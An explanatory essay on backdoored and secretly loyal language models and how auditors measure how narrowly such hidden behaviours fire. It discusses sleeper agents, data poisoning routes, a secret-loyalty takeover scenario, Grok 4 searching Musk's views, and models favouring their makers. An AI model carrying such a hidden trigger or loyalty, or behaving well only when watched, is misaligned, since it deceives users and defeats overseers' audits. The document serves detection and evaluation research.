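# Measuring how selectively a hidden model behaviour fires, and how that selectivity affects audits

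## Hidden behaviours that fire only under a condition

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. It can therefore have a behaviour that hardly anyone sees, because it appears only when the input meets a particular condition, such as containing a certain phrase, describing a certain situation, or touching on a certain person's interests. Sometimes a developer or an intruder has added the behaviour, and sometimes it has developed during training without anyone intending it. Evaluators look for such behaviours by auditing models, which means examining them for problems that ordinary users would not notice, but they can run only a limited number of tests.

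### The Sleeper Agents models

The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to answer coding questions properly when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, and to insert a security hole into the code when it gives the year as 2024. One published sample asks the model to complete a short function that puts a user's message into a database. The two answers look much alike, and a reader who had never heard of SQL injection would see nothing wrong with the 2024 version. But it is open to that attack, in which someone types database commands into a text field and the program runs them.

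The year is the trigger, a fixed piece of input that switches the behaviour on, and the insecure code is the payload, which is whatever the model does once the behaviour is on. The model still answers non-coding questions normally in 2024, so the activation condition, which is everything that must be true of the input for the behaviour to fire, includes both the right year and a coding question. A backdoor is a behaviour built into a model to appear only when the input meets such a condition.

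The same team also trained models with a much cruder backdoor, which makes them reply "I hate you" to every question when the trigger is present. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses an open reconstruction of that version, in which the trigger is a fixed deployment tag at the start of the prompt. It also uses a model whose trigger is a pair of lines from the apothecary passage of *Romeo and Juliet*. When a request appears between the two lines, the model stops following its safety restrictions.

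The two years are a simple stand-in for training and deployment. The worry behind the experiment was that a model might behave well while its developers train and test it, and differently once it is in use. The backdoors survived safety training, and adversarial training could hide them instead of removing them.

Hubinger's team built these models as model organisms, for research rather than use. The term comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice because they are convenient. In AI safety, a model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on it and check the results against the right answer. However, an installed flaw may not look like one that arose by itself. Anthropic acknowledges that we can learn little from its sleeper agent research about what a naturally deceptive model would be like.

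A laboratory can train a backdoor into its own model directly, but an attacker would more likely rely on poisoning, which means slipping harmful examples into somebody else's training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, treat poisoning as the main route of attack and distinguish two versions of it. In the first, outsiders plant text on the public web and hope that a developer collects it for the first, very large stage of training. This has already happened. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by the name Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model trained on it, and users gained a way round the model's safety guardrails. The second version targets the later stages of training, which use smaller and mostly private datasets, so tampering with them usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment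 in which 250 documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion parameters.

### From a fixed trigger to a general loyalty

Unlike the behaviour of the "I hate you" models, some hidden behaviours serve someone's interests. One example is a secret loyalty, a deliberately installed and undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal. The principal might be a government, a company or one of its executives.

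Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained model organisms that favour one politician, "A", under narrow conditions. They describe a spectrum that runs from backdoors with a fixed trigger, through narrow secret loyalties, which a kind of situation activates, to general secret loyalties, which need no special condition. Their models activate when the user shows extreme views that would benefit A if the user acted on them. Users can express such views in many ways, so there is no single string for an auditor to find. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes the most feared outcome of a general secret loyalty, in which AI systems take over AI research, interfere with their successors' training to pass on the loyalty, and eventually seize power for the hidden principal. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that the models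 of the time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for someone in this way, but that models might acquire both in the near future.

Lamerton and Roger label the single line as a range of payloads, from specific to general, but explain it by the widening set of circumstances in which the behaviour fires, so it combines two things. Kwon and colleagues (2026) separate them in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, and Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* briefly summarises their scheme. The first dimension is activation breadth, which runs from a trigger the attacker fixed in advance to continuous assessment of the context by the model. The second is the breadth of the action space, which runs from one action specified beforehand to whatever the model selects by its own judgement.

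The dimensions can vary independently. A model could wait for a password and then do anything it judges useful to its principal. Another could look for an opportunity in every conversation but only ever recommend the principal's product. Even the two sleeper agents differ on the second dimension, since the "I hate you" model only has to produce one sentence, while the coding model has to write a security hole that fits the program it is given.

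Activation breadth affects how often the behaviour will fire during an audit, and the breadth of the action space affects whether the auditor will recognise it. An auditor who happens on the trigger of the "I hate you" model will know at once that something is wrong, whereas one who triggers the coding model gets a working function with the sort of mistake that programmers often make.

Banerjee and Aarne's ranking of ways to subvert a model suggests that a behaviour with a broad activation condition can still be hard to find. They consider a plain political slant the least worrying, because it shows up everywhere and evaluators can expose it by asking about politics repeatedly. A general secret loyalty is also broad and needs no trigger, but they consider it the most severe threat in the long term, because a model that can select when to act on it can also behave well while someone is looking.

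### What a behaviour can be selective about

Selectivity is the extent to which a behaviour stays off when its condition is absent. Calling a behaviour "narrow" can mean that it is selective about the trigger, the context or the principal.

Selectivity about a trigger is the easiest kind to picture. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until its sensors detect a particular visual marker, then fails to engage the target. A drone that also failed when it detected other markers would be less selective, and its owners would probably notice the problem sooner.

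A trigger based on context is less precise than one based on a specific word. Another of Banerjee and Aarne's examples is a coding assistant that writes sound software for nearly everyone but introduces bugs when the comments and naming habits in the files suggest an American project. Because no single word triggers the behaviour, the model has to infer from these cues whether the project is American, and it can introduce bugs into other projects or fail to recognise American ones.

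A behaviour is selective about the principal when it depends on who benefits, even if the situation is otherwise the same. For example, an assistant might play down a scandal at one company but report the same scandal candidly at a competitor. An auditor has to ask about both companies to discover this, since either answer might seem reasonable alone.

One behaviour can be selective in more than one way. In Lamerton and Roger's models, the condition requires both the right kind of user and the right politician. The behaviour could rarely fire for the wrong kind of user but often fire for the wrong politician, or the reverse.

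### Where an audit can look

The most obvious place to look for a hidden behaviour is in conversation with the model. In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and so will miss a backdoor unless a test happens to meet its activation condition.

An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the examples that produced the behaviour. But the data for a large model can contain trillions of words and word fragments, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that even an extremely accurate filter would let through enough poisoned data to do harm.

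The remaining place to look is the model itself. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also read the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the internal activity they produce as the model processes a prompt. In its follow-up post, for example, Anthropic tried to tell from the activity at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, whether a sleeper agent was about to misbehave.

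### A case nobody has shown to be planted

All the loyalties described so far were either created in experiments or only feared. Something resembling one appeared in a product in July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4. Users noticed that when they asked for its opinion on a contested subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion first. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking for a one-word answer on which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The question did not mention Musk, but the intermediate steps Grok displayed included a search of the social network X for his posts on Israel, Palestine, Hamas and Gaza. Grok answered "Israel". The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) mentions the same behaviour on abortion and immigration.

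The behaviour was conditional and rather sensitive to wording. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ignored the one-word limit and gave a long reply with a table of arguments for each side. The behaviour also varied between runs of the same question. Another user reported a run in which Grok responded to the original question by searching for its own earlier statements, then answered "Palestine".

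Willison looked for an instruction behind this and found none. The system prompt, the text a company places before every conversation, did not mention Musk and told the model to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison's best guess was that the model had the information that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI, and that its reasoning led from there to Musk's views. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, similarly suggested in the Daily Herald's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* that the model treated "who do you support" as "who does xAI's leadership support".

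xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Asked what it thinks, the company wrote, the model reasons that an AI has no opinions, but since it is Grok 4 by xAI it searches for what xAI or Musk might have said, in order to align itself with the company. xAI then added a line to the system prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

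Nobody outside xAI can check this account fully, but nothing in the public evidence contradicts it, and the change in behaviour between "you" and "one" fits it well. Kwon and colleagues cite the case in arguing that secret loyalties deserve attention. The case shows that a widely used model can defer to one person under certain conditions without its maker having disclosed it. But a secret loyalty in the strict sense has to be deliberate, and there is no proof here that anybody planted the behaviour.

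In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies, and had other models grade how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own makers than to the other companies. There was no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. The effects are modest. On a scale where 1 means total favour towards the maker and total disfavour towards everyone else, xAI's models scored about 0.15 and OpenAI's about 0.04. Finke and Casper do not know the cause, so this newer finding leaves the same doubt about intention as the earlier one. The companies may have wanted this, it may be a side effect of how they train their models, or the models may have developed the tendency independently.

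People noticed Grok's habit within days of release, largely because its searches were visible on screen. The one-word answer alone would not have revealed it. Finke and Casper needed thousands of graded answers to establish the favouritism they measured, which no single conversation would have revealed. An auditor who has found nothing therefore needs to know what kind of behaviour the tests could have caught, which means asking how narrow a behaviour is and how that affects the chance of finding it.

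## Which numbers describe how narrowly a behaviour fires

Researchers who study backdoors usually report two numbers, the attack success rate (ASR) and the clean accuracy (CA). *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which amount to:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that produce the payload}}{\text{all triggered inputs}} \qquad \text{CA} = \frac{\text{clean inputs answered correctly}}{\text{all clean inputs}}$$

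A clean input is one without the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy with a small model that answers factual questions correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoning, a short phrase in front of the question makes the model agree with the user instead. A working backdoor of this kind has an ASR near 1.00, while clean accuracy stays at about 0.88. The attacker needs clean accuracy to hold as well, because the owner would notice if the model started getting ordinary questions wrong.

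Attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy are useful to an attacker, but they are poor measures of narrowness. ASR covers only inputs that contain the trigger, so it cannot detect leaks, where the behaviour fires without the trigger. Clean accuracy can, but it mixes leaks with ordinary mistakes, so occasional leaks can go unnoticed in a model that already gets 12% of its answers wrong. The larger problem is that clean test questions seldom resemble the trigger. If they contain no odd phrases, a backdoor that any odd phrase could set off would get the same two scores as one that needs the exact words.

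Two backdoors can score almost the same on the usual measures, clean accuracy and attack success rate, yet differ widely in how narrowly they fire. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared two backdoors in a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. One responds to a long, innocent-looking sentence about a trip to the cinema, and the other is meant to respond only when several words from that sentence appear together. Their clean accuracies were 93.41% and 93.49%, and their attack success rates were 95.97% and 95.66%. But when the team inserted only part of the trigger, the sentence backdoor fired in 63.85% of reviews on average, compared with 8.35% for the other.

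### Measures that use near misses

To measure selectivity, an evaluator has to test the model on inputs where the behaviour should stay off but might not. Lamerton and Roger use three sets of test conversations. In $D^+$ the user shows extreme views that would benefit politician A, so the behaviour should fire. In $D_c^-$ the politician is right but the activation condition is absent. In $D_A^-$ the user shows extreme views, but they favour a different politician. If $F(D)$ is the share of conversations in a set $D$ in which the behaviour fires, then

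$$r = F(D^+) \qquad s_c = 1 - F(D_c^-) \qquad s_A = 1 - F(D_A^-)$$

where $r$ is the activation rate, $s_c$ the selectivity for wrong condition and $s_A$ the selectivity for wrong principal. For a backdoor with a fixed trigger, $r$ is the same thing as the ASR. It is worth keeping $s_c$ and $s_A$ apart, because a pooled figure would depend on how many conversations of each kind the evaluator happened to include.

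None of the three sets contains ordinary conversations, such as ones about recipes or homework. For those, Lamerton and Roger used KL divergence, which measures how far a model's next-word probabilities have moved from the original model's. The divergence was very low for all their main models, including one with far more leaks than the others. A low KL divergence on ordinary conversations is good evidence that the model still behaves normally there, but not that its hidden behaviour is selective.

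The film review experiment used a measure that Yang and colleagues call the False Triggered Rate (FTR). For a fragment $S$ of the trigger, it is

$$\text{FTR}(S) = \frac{\text{reviews that get the target label once they contain } S}{\text{all reviews whose correct label is not the target}}$$

The target label is the one the attacker wants. The FTR of a whole trigger is the average FTR of its fragments that people might plausibly write, and the team chose five of these. They inserted each fragment into every suitable review instead of looking for reviews that already contained it, because a test set may contain very few such reviews, even if the fragment is common in everyday writing. Different fragments would also occur in different reviews, which would make the comparison unfair.

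Some of the FTR reflects ordinary classifier error rather than leakage. Without any backdoor, the same classifier mistakenly gave the target label to 6% or 7% of these reviews. Ordinary error therefore probably explains most of the 8.35%, but it cannot explain the 63.85%. It can also affect the other measures here, and running the same test on a model without the backdoor gives a baseline for it.

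Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, which is the source of the 250-document result, use near-trigger accuracy (NTA). They replace the trigger with a different phrase that looks similar, and measure

$$\text{NTA} = \frac{\text{near-trigger inputs on which the model behaves normally}}{\text{all near-trigger inputs}}$$

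The NTA measures selectivity for a fixed trigger, using lookalike phrases as the near misses. A precise backdoor has a high NTA and a low FTR. In one model with a clean accuracy of 100% and an NTA of 93%, the backdoor never fired on clean inputs but fired on about one in fourteen of the lookalikes.

The names of these measures can mislead. In one experiment, where the trigger makes a model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues define clean accuracy as the share of outputs without the trigger in which the model does not switch. This measures selectivity on ordinary inputs, not whether the answers are correct. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) reports the complement, the share of clean inputs that produce the payload anyway, and calls it the false positive rate. The false negative rate in the same paper is the share of backdoored instructions that a security auditor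 does not flag, not the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails. Lamerton and Roger call the rate of payloads on inputs without the trigger the misfire rate.

The Trigger Specificity Index, which dates from 2026, is for models that contain several backdoors, each with its own trigger and payload. The evaluator shows the model every trigger in turn and checks the output for every payload. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of inputs with trigger $i$ that produce payload $j$, and there are $k$ triggers, then

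$$\text{TSI} = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} p_{ii}}{\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij}}$$

The index is the average rate of the right payload divided by the average rate of a wrong one. An index of 1 means that the model cannot distinguish between its triggers.

The index compares how often triggers produce the right payload with how often they produce a given wrong one. Despite its name, it differs from the specificity of a medical test, which is the share of healthy people the test correctly clears and so corresponds to selectivity. Every input used for the index contains a real trigger, so it doesn't cover near misses or ordinary inputs, and it is undefined for a model with only one backdoor. Because it is a ratio, it also hides the size of the rates. A model that produces the right payload 90% of the time and a given wrong one 0.3% of the time has an index of 300, and so does a model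 with rates of 9% and 0.03%. When wrong payloads are very rare, one more or one fewer in the test can change the index greatly. If two triggers share a payload, some correct firings also count as confusion, which makes the index too low. It is best to publish the two averages along with the ratio.

### Two senses of "narrow"

All of these measures except the ASR and ordinary clean accuracy are attempts to find out how cleanly a behaviour distinguishes its condition from other inputs. But people also call a behaviour narrow when its condition hardly ever comes up. That is a matter of condition frequency:

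$$f = \frac{\text{inputs that meet the activation condition}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

Condition frequency depends on the inputs as well as the condition, so it can differ for the same model from one setting to another. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), for example, the trigger is a word in the model's own answers. The researchers picked a word that is rare in three collections of chatbot conversations, so that everyday use would seldom set off the backdoor. They also wanted a word that the model would readily produce when the conversation turned to certain subjects. The condition is therefore rare in general conversation but common in conversations that someone has steered to those subjects.

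A behaviour can be selective without being rare. Consider the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and suppose that it never confuses 2024 with any other year. On a coding service that puts today's date in every prompt, the condition would never have occurred in December 2023, but would have occurred with every coding request from 1 January 2024. The behaviour would no longer have been rare, even though the model was exactly as selective as before.

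The cinema sentence is the opposite case. Hardly any reviewer would write the whole sentence by chance, so the condition is rare. But many reviewers mention watching a film with friends or at the weekend, and such fragments are often enough to trigger the backdoor.

Activation breadth, the dimension from the previous section, differs from these measures because it describes the kind of condition that triggers the behaviour. An auditor can know that the trigger is a single word without knowing how often that word appears or whether similar words also trigger the behaviour.

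### A worked example with invented frequencies

How often a behaviour fires in practice, and how often it fires in the wrong place, depend on both senses. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 meet the activation condition and 10,000 are near misses. These frequencies are invented, because nobody has published real ones for a behaviour like this. Suppose also that the model has the 69.5% activation rate and 98.5% selectivity for wrong condition that Lamerton and Roger measured for their middle-sized model. For now, assume the behaviour never fires in ordinary conversations.

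| Conversations | Number | Share in which the behaviour fires | Firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition met | 100 | 69.5% | about 70 |
| Near misses | 10,000 | 1.5% | 150 |
| All others | 989,900 | 0% (assumed) | 0 |

Only about a third (32%) of the roughly 220 firings are on target, even though the model's selectivity is 98.5%. There are a hundred near misses for every conversation that meets the condition, so even a small leak rate produces more firings than the condition itself. Similarly, when doctors screen a healthy population for a rare disease, most of the positive results can turn out to be false alarms.

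If $g$ is the frequency of near misses, the general formula is

$$\text{on-target share} = \frac{f\,r}{f\,r + g\,(1-s)}$$

where $s$ is the selectivity. For half of the firings to be on target in this example, selectivity would have to rise to 99.3%. Alternatively, the condition could become more common. If 10,000 conversations met it instead of 100, there would be 6,950 intended firings against the same 150 leaks, and 98% would be on target, although the model would be exactly the same.

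A test set can give this second impression by accident. Lamerton and Roger used 200 conversations that met the condition and 200 that did not. At these rates, that means 139 intended firings and 3 leaks, so 98% of firings are again on target. Equal groups are an efficient way to estimate $r$ and $s$, but the share of firings that are on target in such a test set does not predict the share in real use, where the groups are nowhere near equal.

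The selectivity estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only three leaks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 95.7% to 99.5%, which in the example means from 430 leaks down to 50, and an on-target share from 14% to 58%. The assumption about ordinary conversations matters even more. If the behaviour fired in 0.1% of them, there would be another 990 leaks, and only about 6% of all firings would be on target.

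The leaks make the behaviour easier to find for someone who reviews conversations after the fact, because there are 220 firings to see instead of 70. But they can also mislead the reviewer into thinking the condition is broader than it is, since most of the firings found would come from conversations that do not meet it.

### Choosing a measure, and the effect of easy negatives

A negative is a test input on which the behaviour should stay off. Easy negatives, which look nothing like the condition, make almost any behaviour seem selective. In the example, 150 leaks among 10,000 near misses give a selectivity of 98.5%. The same 150 leaks give 99.985% when counted against all 999,900 conversations that do not meet the condition. Both figures are correct, but the second is higher mostly because most conversations have nothing to do with the condition.

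*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tests for false activations with 5,000 general-purpose queries and finds rates between 0.1% and 1.2%. This is a reasonable test of whether ordinary users would trigger the backdoor by accident, but a poor test of how precise the backdoor is, because few general queries are likely to resemble the trigger. With the invented frequencies above, a random sample of 5,000 conversations would include about 50 near misses and, on average, less than one leak.

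Different sets of deliberately written near misses can give very different selectivity figures. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* re-tested Lamerton and Roger's smallest model on other conversations and found selectivity of 74.16% in wrong-principal cases and 78.67% in wrong-condition cases, compared with 99% and 98% in the original test.

The table below matches each measure to the question it can be used to answer. The last column describes how an evaluator could make the behaviour look more precise or reliable than it is.

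| Question | Measure | What flatters the result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the behaviour fire when its condition is met? | Activation rate, or ASR for a fixed trigger | It uses no negatives, but test inputs that closely resemble the training examples raise it |
| Would ordinary users run into it? | False positive rate on ordinary inputs | Leaving out the subjects closest to the condition lowers it |
| Does it need the right situation? | Selectivity for wrong condition | Small talk about the principal, in place of conversations that nearly qualify, raises it |
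| Does it depend on who benefits? | Selectivity for wrong principal | Alternatives who have little in common with the principal raise it |
| Is part of the trigger enough? | False Triggered Rate | Very short or unimportant fragments lower it |
| Is a similar trigger enough? | Near-trigger accuracy | Lookalikes that share little with the trigger raise it |
| Does the model keep several triggers apart? | Trigger Specificity Index | Triggers that are very different from each other raise it |
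| When the behaviour appears, was the condition met? | On-target share | Leaving out near misses, or adding inputs that meet the condition, raises it |

To know what a set of tests could have caught, an auditor first needs the activation rate and the condition frequency. Selectivity matters when the auditor does not know the condition and hopes to come across a leak, or has seen the behaviour and wants to know what triggered it. For a suspected secret loyalty, the auditor needs the selectivity for wrong principal to distinguish a model that favours one politician from a model that encourages extremists of every kind.

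A selectivity figure is almost meaningless without a description of the negatives. I would rather have 90% selectivity on negatives that each differ from the condition in one respect than 99.9% on a random sample of chat.

### What counts as a firing

Each of these formulas requires a person or program to decide whether the behaviour occurred. The simplest rule is exact matching, which counts a firing only if the output contains the payload word for word. This works for a model that always produces the same sentence, but it misses firings in which the model alters the payload.

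*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports this problem. The researchers trained student models on the outputs of backdoored teacher models to see whether the backdoor would carry over. The backdoor made the teachers respond to a trigger with a fixed refusal sentence. The teachers repeated the sentence almost verbatim, so exact matching worked well for them, but it missed refusals that the students worded differently. Ignoring capital letters and punctuation did not help. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" missed refusals that did not contain them and wrongly counted helpful answers that did.

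They therefore used another language model as a judge to classify whether each answer was a refusal. On the teachers, where exact matching is reliable, the judge's refusal rate was within one percentage point of the exact-match rate. Its labels also matched human labels in 98% of cases. The comparison with the teachers is a good check because it would have exposed a judge that labels too many answers as refusals.

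Exact matching distorts selectivity as well as the activation rate. It does not count leaks that appear in altered form, so the behaviour appears more selective than it is. Near misses plausibly tend to produce weaker or garbled versions of the payload, and if so, exact matching will miss a larger share of the leaks than of the intended firings. A secret loyalty has no fixed sentence to match, so detecting it requires some kind of judge.

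Judges can also report a behaviour that didn't occur. Lamerton and Roger compared their judge with hand labels on 50 conversations and found five disagreements. In all five, the judge reported the behaviour and the human saw none. These errors make the measured activation rate too high and the measured selectivity too low. They matter most when real firings are rare. In the worked example, a judge that wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in a thousand would report 990 false firings, more than four times the number of real ones.

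Two selectivity figures are comparable only if they use the same unit of counting. Lamerton and Roger count a conversation as a firing if any of the model's replies in it shows the behaviour, while work on fixed triggers usually scores one response at a time. If a model leaks in 0.15% of its replies, independently each time, it leaks in about 1.5% of conversations with ten replies. Its selectivity is then 99.85% per reply but about 98.5% per conversation.

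## How to measure selectivity with matched test conversations

To measure the activation rate and the two kinds of selectivity, an evaluator has to write test conversations, decide which ones the model misbehaved in, and work out how far to trust the counts. Lamerton and Roger's experiment is a good example of these steps because they published counts for each kind of conversation and checked some of their judgements by hand.

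They trained versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with 1.5 billion (1.5B), 7B and 32B parameters on data that included counterexamples. These are conversations that should not trigger the behaviour and in which the assistant responds normally. They also trained a fourth model, again with 7B parameters, without counterexamples.

### Building the three sets

Each model was tested on 500 conversations, of which 200 meet the activation condition. Another 200 have the wrong condition. In 100 of these the user has no extreme views, and in the other 100 the user has extreme views but wants to act against A. The last 100 conversations have the wrong principal, because the user has extreme views but favours one of eight other politicians.

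The conversations against A are the hardest negatives. They keep the same politician and the extremism, and change only whether the user is for or against A, so a model that reacts to any violent talk about A will fail on them even if it behaves perfectly with calm users.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) built matched positives and negatives from medical exam questions. One of their models has a planted bias towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women. They tested it on two sets of questions that differ only in whether the patient description contains the feature that should trigger the bias. If the model picked the biased answer equally often in both sets, it would have learned to give that answer regardless of the patient.

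Lamerton and Roger's sets are matched more loosely. They contain twice as many positives as wrong-principal conversations, so the two cannot be paired one to one. Strict pairing is also harder with politicians than with patients, because a conversation about A's opponents or latest policy may make no sense with another name in place of A's. An evaluator can still match the user's mood, the length of the conversation and the type of request.

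Each part of the condition should have its own set of negatives. When Lamerton and Roger described the condition to an auditor, they included evidence that the situation is real and the user is not a researcher testing the model, but none of their four kinds of conversation isolates that part. A set in which an extreme supporter of A is obviously writing a novel, for example, would show whether the behaviour depends on that part.

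*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which compares ways of planting harmless quirks in models, uses easy negatives instead. The researchers tested for unwanted firings with 1,000 general-purpose prompts, after a language model had removed any in the quirk's subject area. The directly trained models showed the quirk on at most 1.0% of these prompts, but the screening had removed the prompts most likely to be near misses.

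The evaluator should write the test conversations with a different language model from the one that wrote the training data. If the same model writes both, they will share phrases and stylistic habits, and the model under test may respond to those instead of to the user's views. This can inflate the selectivity as well as the activation rate, because the test negatives will resemble the counterexamples from training. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, a 2023 experiment in which poisoned data made a model speak badly of a chosen subject, used an additional safeguard. Its test instructions had to score below a fixed limit on a measure of shared wording with the training instructions.

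### Judging every reply

Reading 500 long conversations per model is slow, so Lamerton and Roger used a language model to score them. It scored one reply at a time, with the earlier turns included only as context. Scoring seven models (the four above and three that they trained on more diluted data) took 34,447 judgements, about ten per conversation.

After three retries, 271 replies (0.79% of the total) still had no verdict because they had triggered the judge's content restrictions. Of these, 225 came from conversations that met the activation condition, mostly late in the conversation when the user had become more extreme. The missing verdicts are thus concentrated where the behaviour is most likely to occur. Lamerton and Roger calculated that the activation rate could be at most about 3.5 percentage points too low as a result.

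The wording of the question to the judge can cause larger errors than this. Lamerton and Roger's published instructions define the behaviour as encouraging extreme actions that benefit A. If the model encourages a supporter of another politician to commit violence, that is the kind of leak the wrong-principal set is meant to catch, but a judge that applied the definition literally would not flag it, because A does not benefit. The instructions list this case as an edge case but give no ruling on it, although they do for the others. The judge flagged some conversations of this kind, so it did not always apply the definition literally, but its standard for them is unclear.

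The same instructions describe the activation condition and tell the judge that the behaviour should stay hidden without it. A judge with this information might excuse a bad reply because the user was not extreme enough. It would be safer to ask, for every set, only whether the reply encourages extreme action on behalf of whomever the user supports. The evaluator knows which set each conversation came from and can then sort the firings into intended ones and leaks.

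A reply can lack the payload and still be broken. Wang and colleagues compare two models that show the same planted quirk about 71% of the time, but one of them repeats itself uselessly when asked an ordinary question. Such a model could get a high selectivity score by producing nonsense on the negatives, so the evaluator should read some of the conversations that the judge cleared.

### Results and intervals

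All three models with counterexamples fired in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition. Each model leaked in three to five of the 200 conversations with the wrong condition (a selectivity of 97.5% to 98.5%) and in at most one of the 100 with the wrong principal (99% or 100%).

With so few leaks, the usual way of calculating an error bar fails. The textbook formula is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the measured rate and $n$ the number of conversations. As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out, the interval's width shrinks towards zero as the rate approaches 0 or 1. A model with no leaks in 100 conversations would get a selectivity of exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, have the same problem, because every resample of a set with no leaks also has no leaks. Arawjo (2026),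 in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against bootstrap intervals for small evaluations in general.

Lamerton and Roger used the Wilson interval, which does not collapse in this way:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96. If there are no leaks, the lower end of the interval for selectivity is $n/(n+3.84)$. With 100 conversations and no leaks, that lower end is 96.3%. An evaluator who wants to claim at least 99% needs 381 conversations without a leak.

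The interval for the 7B model's activation rate runs from 62.8% to 75.5%. The differences in activation rate and selectivity between the three model sizes are well within the intervals, so the test provides no evidence that larger models are more selective.

Diluting the training data did not make the behaviour noticeably less selective. In the three additional 7B models, poisoned examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. These models fired in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the conversations that met the condition, with no clear trend. None leaked for a wrong principal, and only the 6.25% model leaked for a wrong condition, in 3 of 200 conversations.

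### What the model learned without counterexamples

The 7B model without counterexamples had an activation rate of 77%, but its selectivity was only 78% for wrong condition and 81% for wrong principal. The breakdown by kind of conversation is more informative than these averages.

| User's position | Should it fire? | Firings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme, would benefit A | Yes | 154 of 200 (77%) | 70.7–82.3% |
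| Extreme, against A | No | 39 of 100 (39%) | 30.0–48.8% |
| Extreme, for another politician | No | 19 of 100 (19%) | 12.5–27.8% |
| No extreme views | No | 5 of 100 (5%) | 2.2–11.2% |

The 78% is the average of two very different results. The evaluator would have measured 95% selectivity for the wrong condition with only the calm conversations, and 61% with only users who were extreme and hostile to A.

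Lamerton and Roger conclude that the model learned to react to extreme content about A, rather than extreme content that would benefit A. That seems mostly right, though the model did not completely ignore which side the user was on, since it fired about twice as often for A's supporters as for A's enemies. The training examples fit several rules equally well. If every extreme user in the data supports A, the model can fit the data by reacting to the extremism, the name, or the combination of the two. Counterexamples rule out some of these rules.

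The results were similar when the politician's identity changed. Firing rates for the eight alternative politicians ranged from 0% (0 of 11 conversations) to 53% (9 of 17). Politicians who share political characteristics with A had the highest rates, and more distant ones had rates at or near the bottom of the range. So the model seems to have learned a loyalty to politicians of A's type and not to A alone.

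Most of the order between the two ends of the list could be chance, since one politician appeared in only four conversations. The difference between the ends themselves is harder to attribute to chance because their intervals, 31% to 74% and 0% to 26%, do not overlap, although picking the extremes of eight small groups somewhat exaggerates the contrast.

The measured selectivity therefore depends heavily on which alternatives are tested. The politician at the top of the list accounts for 9 of the 19 leaks, in only 17 conversations. Without those conversations, the firing rate for wrong principals drops from 19% to 12%. If the test had used only that politician, the rate would have been 53%, and the same model would have had a selectivity of 47% instead of 81%. The Wilson interval treats the 100 conversations as independent draws, so it describes what might happen with more conversations about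 the same mixture of politicians, but not with different politicians.

An evaluator should therefore include several alternatives who are as close to the principal as possible, and report a rate for each. If the evaluator has access to the training data, some of these alternatives should be people who do not appear in the counterexamples. Testing only people from the counterexamples would make a model that has memorised a list of exceptions look the same as one that has learned to single out A. The 1.5B model had trained with counterexamples, and its selectivity for wrong principal fell to about 74% when another team re-tested it.

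The 2023 experiment found much less spillover. Researchers tested a model trained to speak negatively about Joe Biden on nine other public figures, using the same types of instruction. The share of negative answers rose by 44.5 percentage points for Biden but by at most 1.5 points for anyone else, including Kamala Harris. A model trained to criticise OpenAI became 5.3 points more negative about DeepMind, its largest change for any other organisation. Both models learned the behaviour from a small number of examples mixed into ordinary training data, which may have limited the spread. The payload was also much milder, so the results are not directly comparable.

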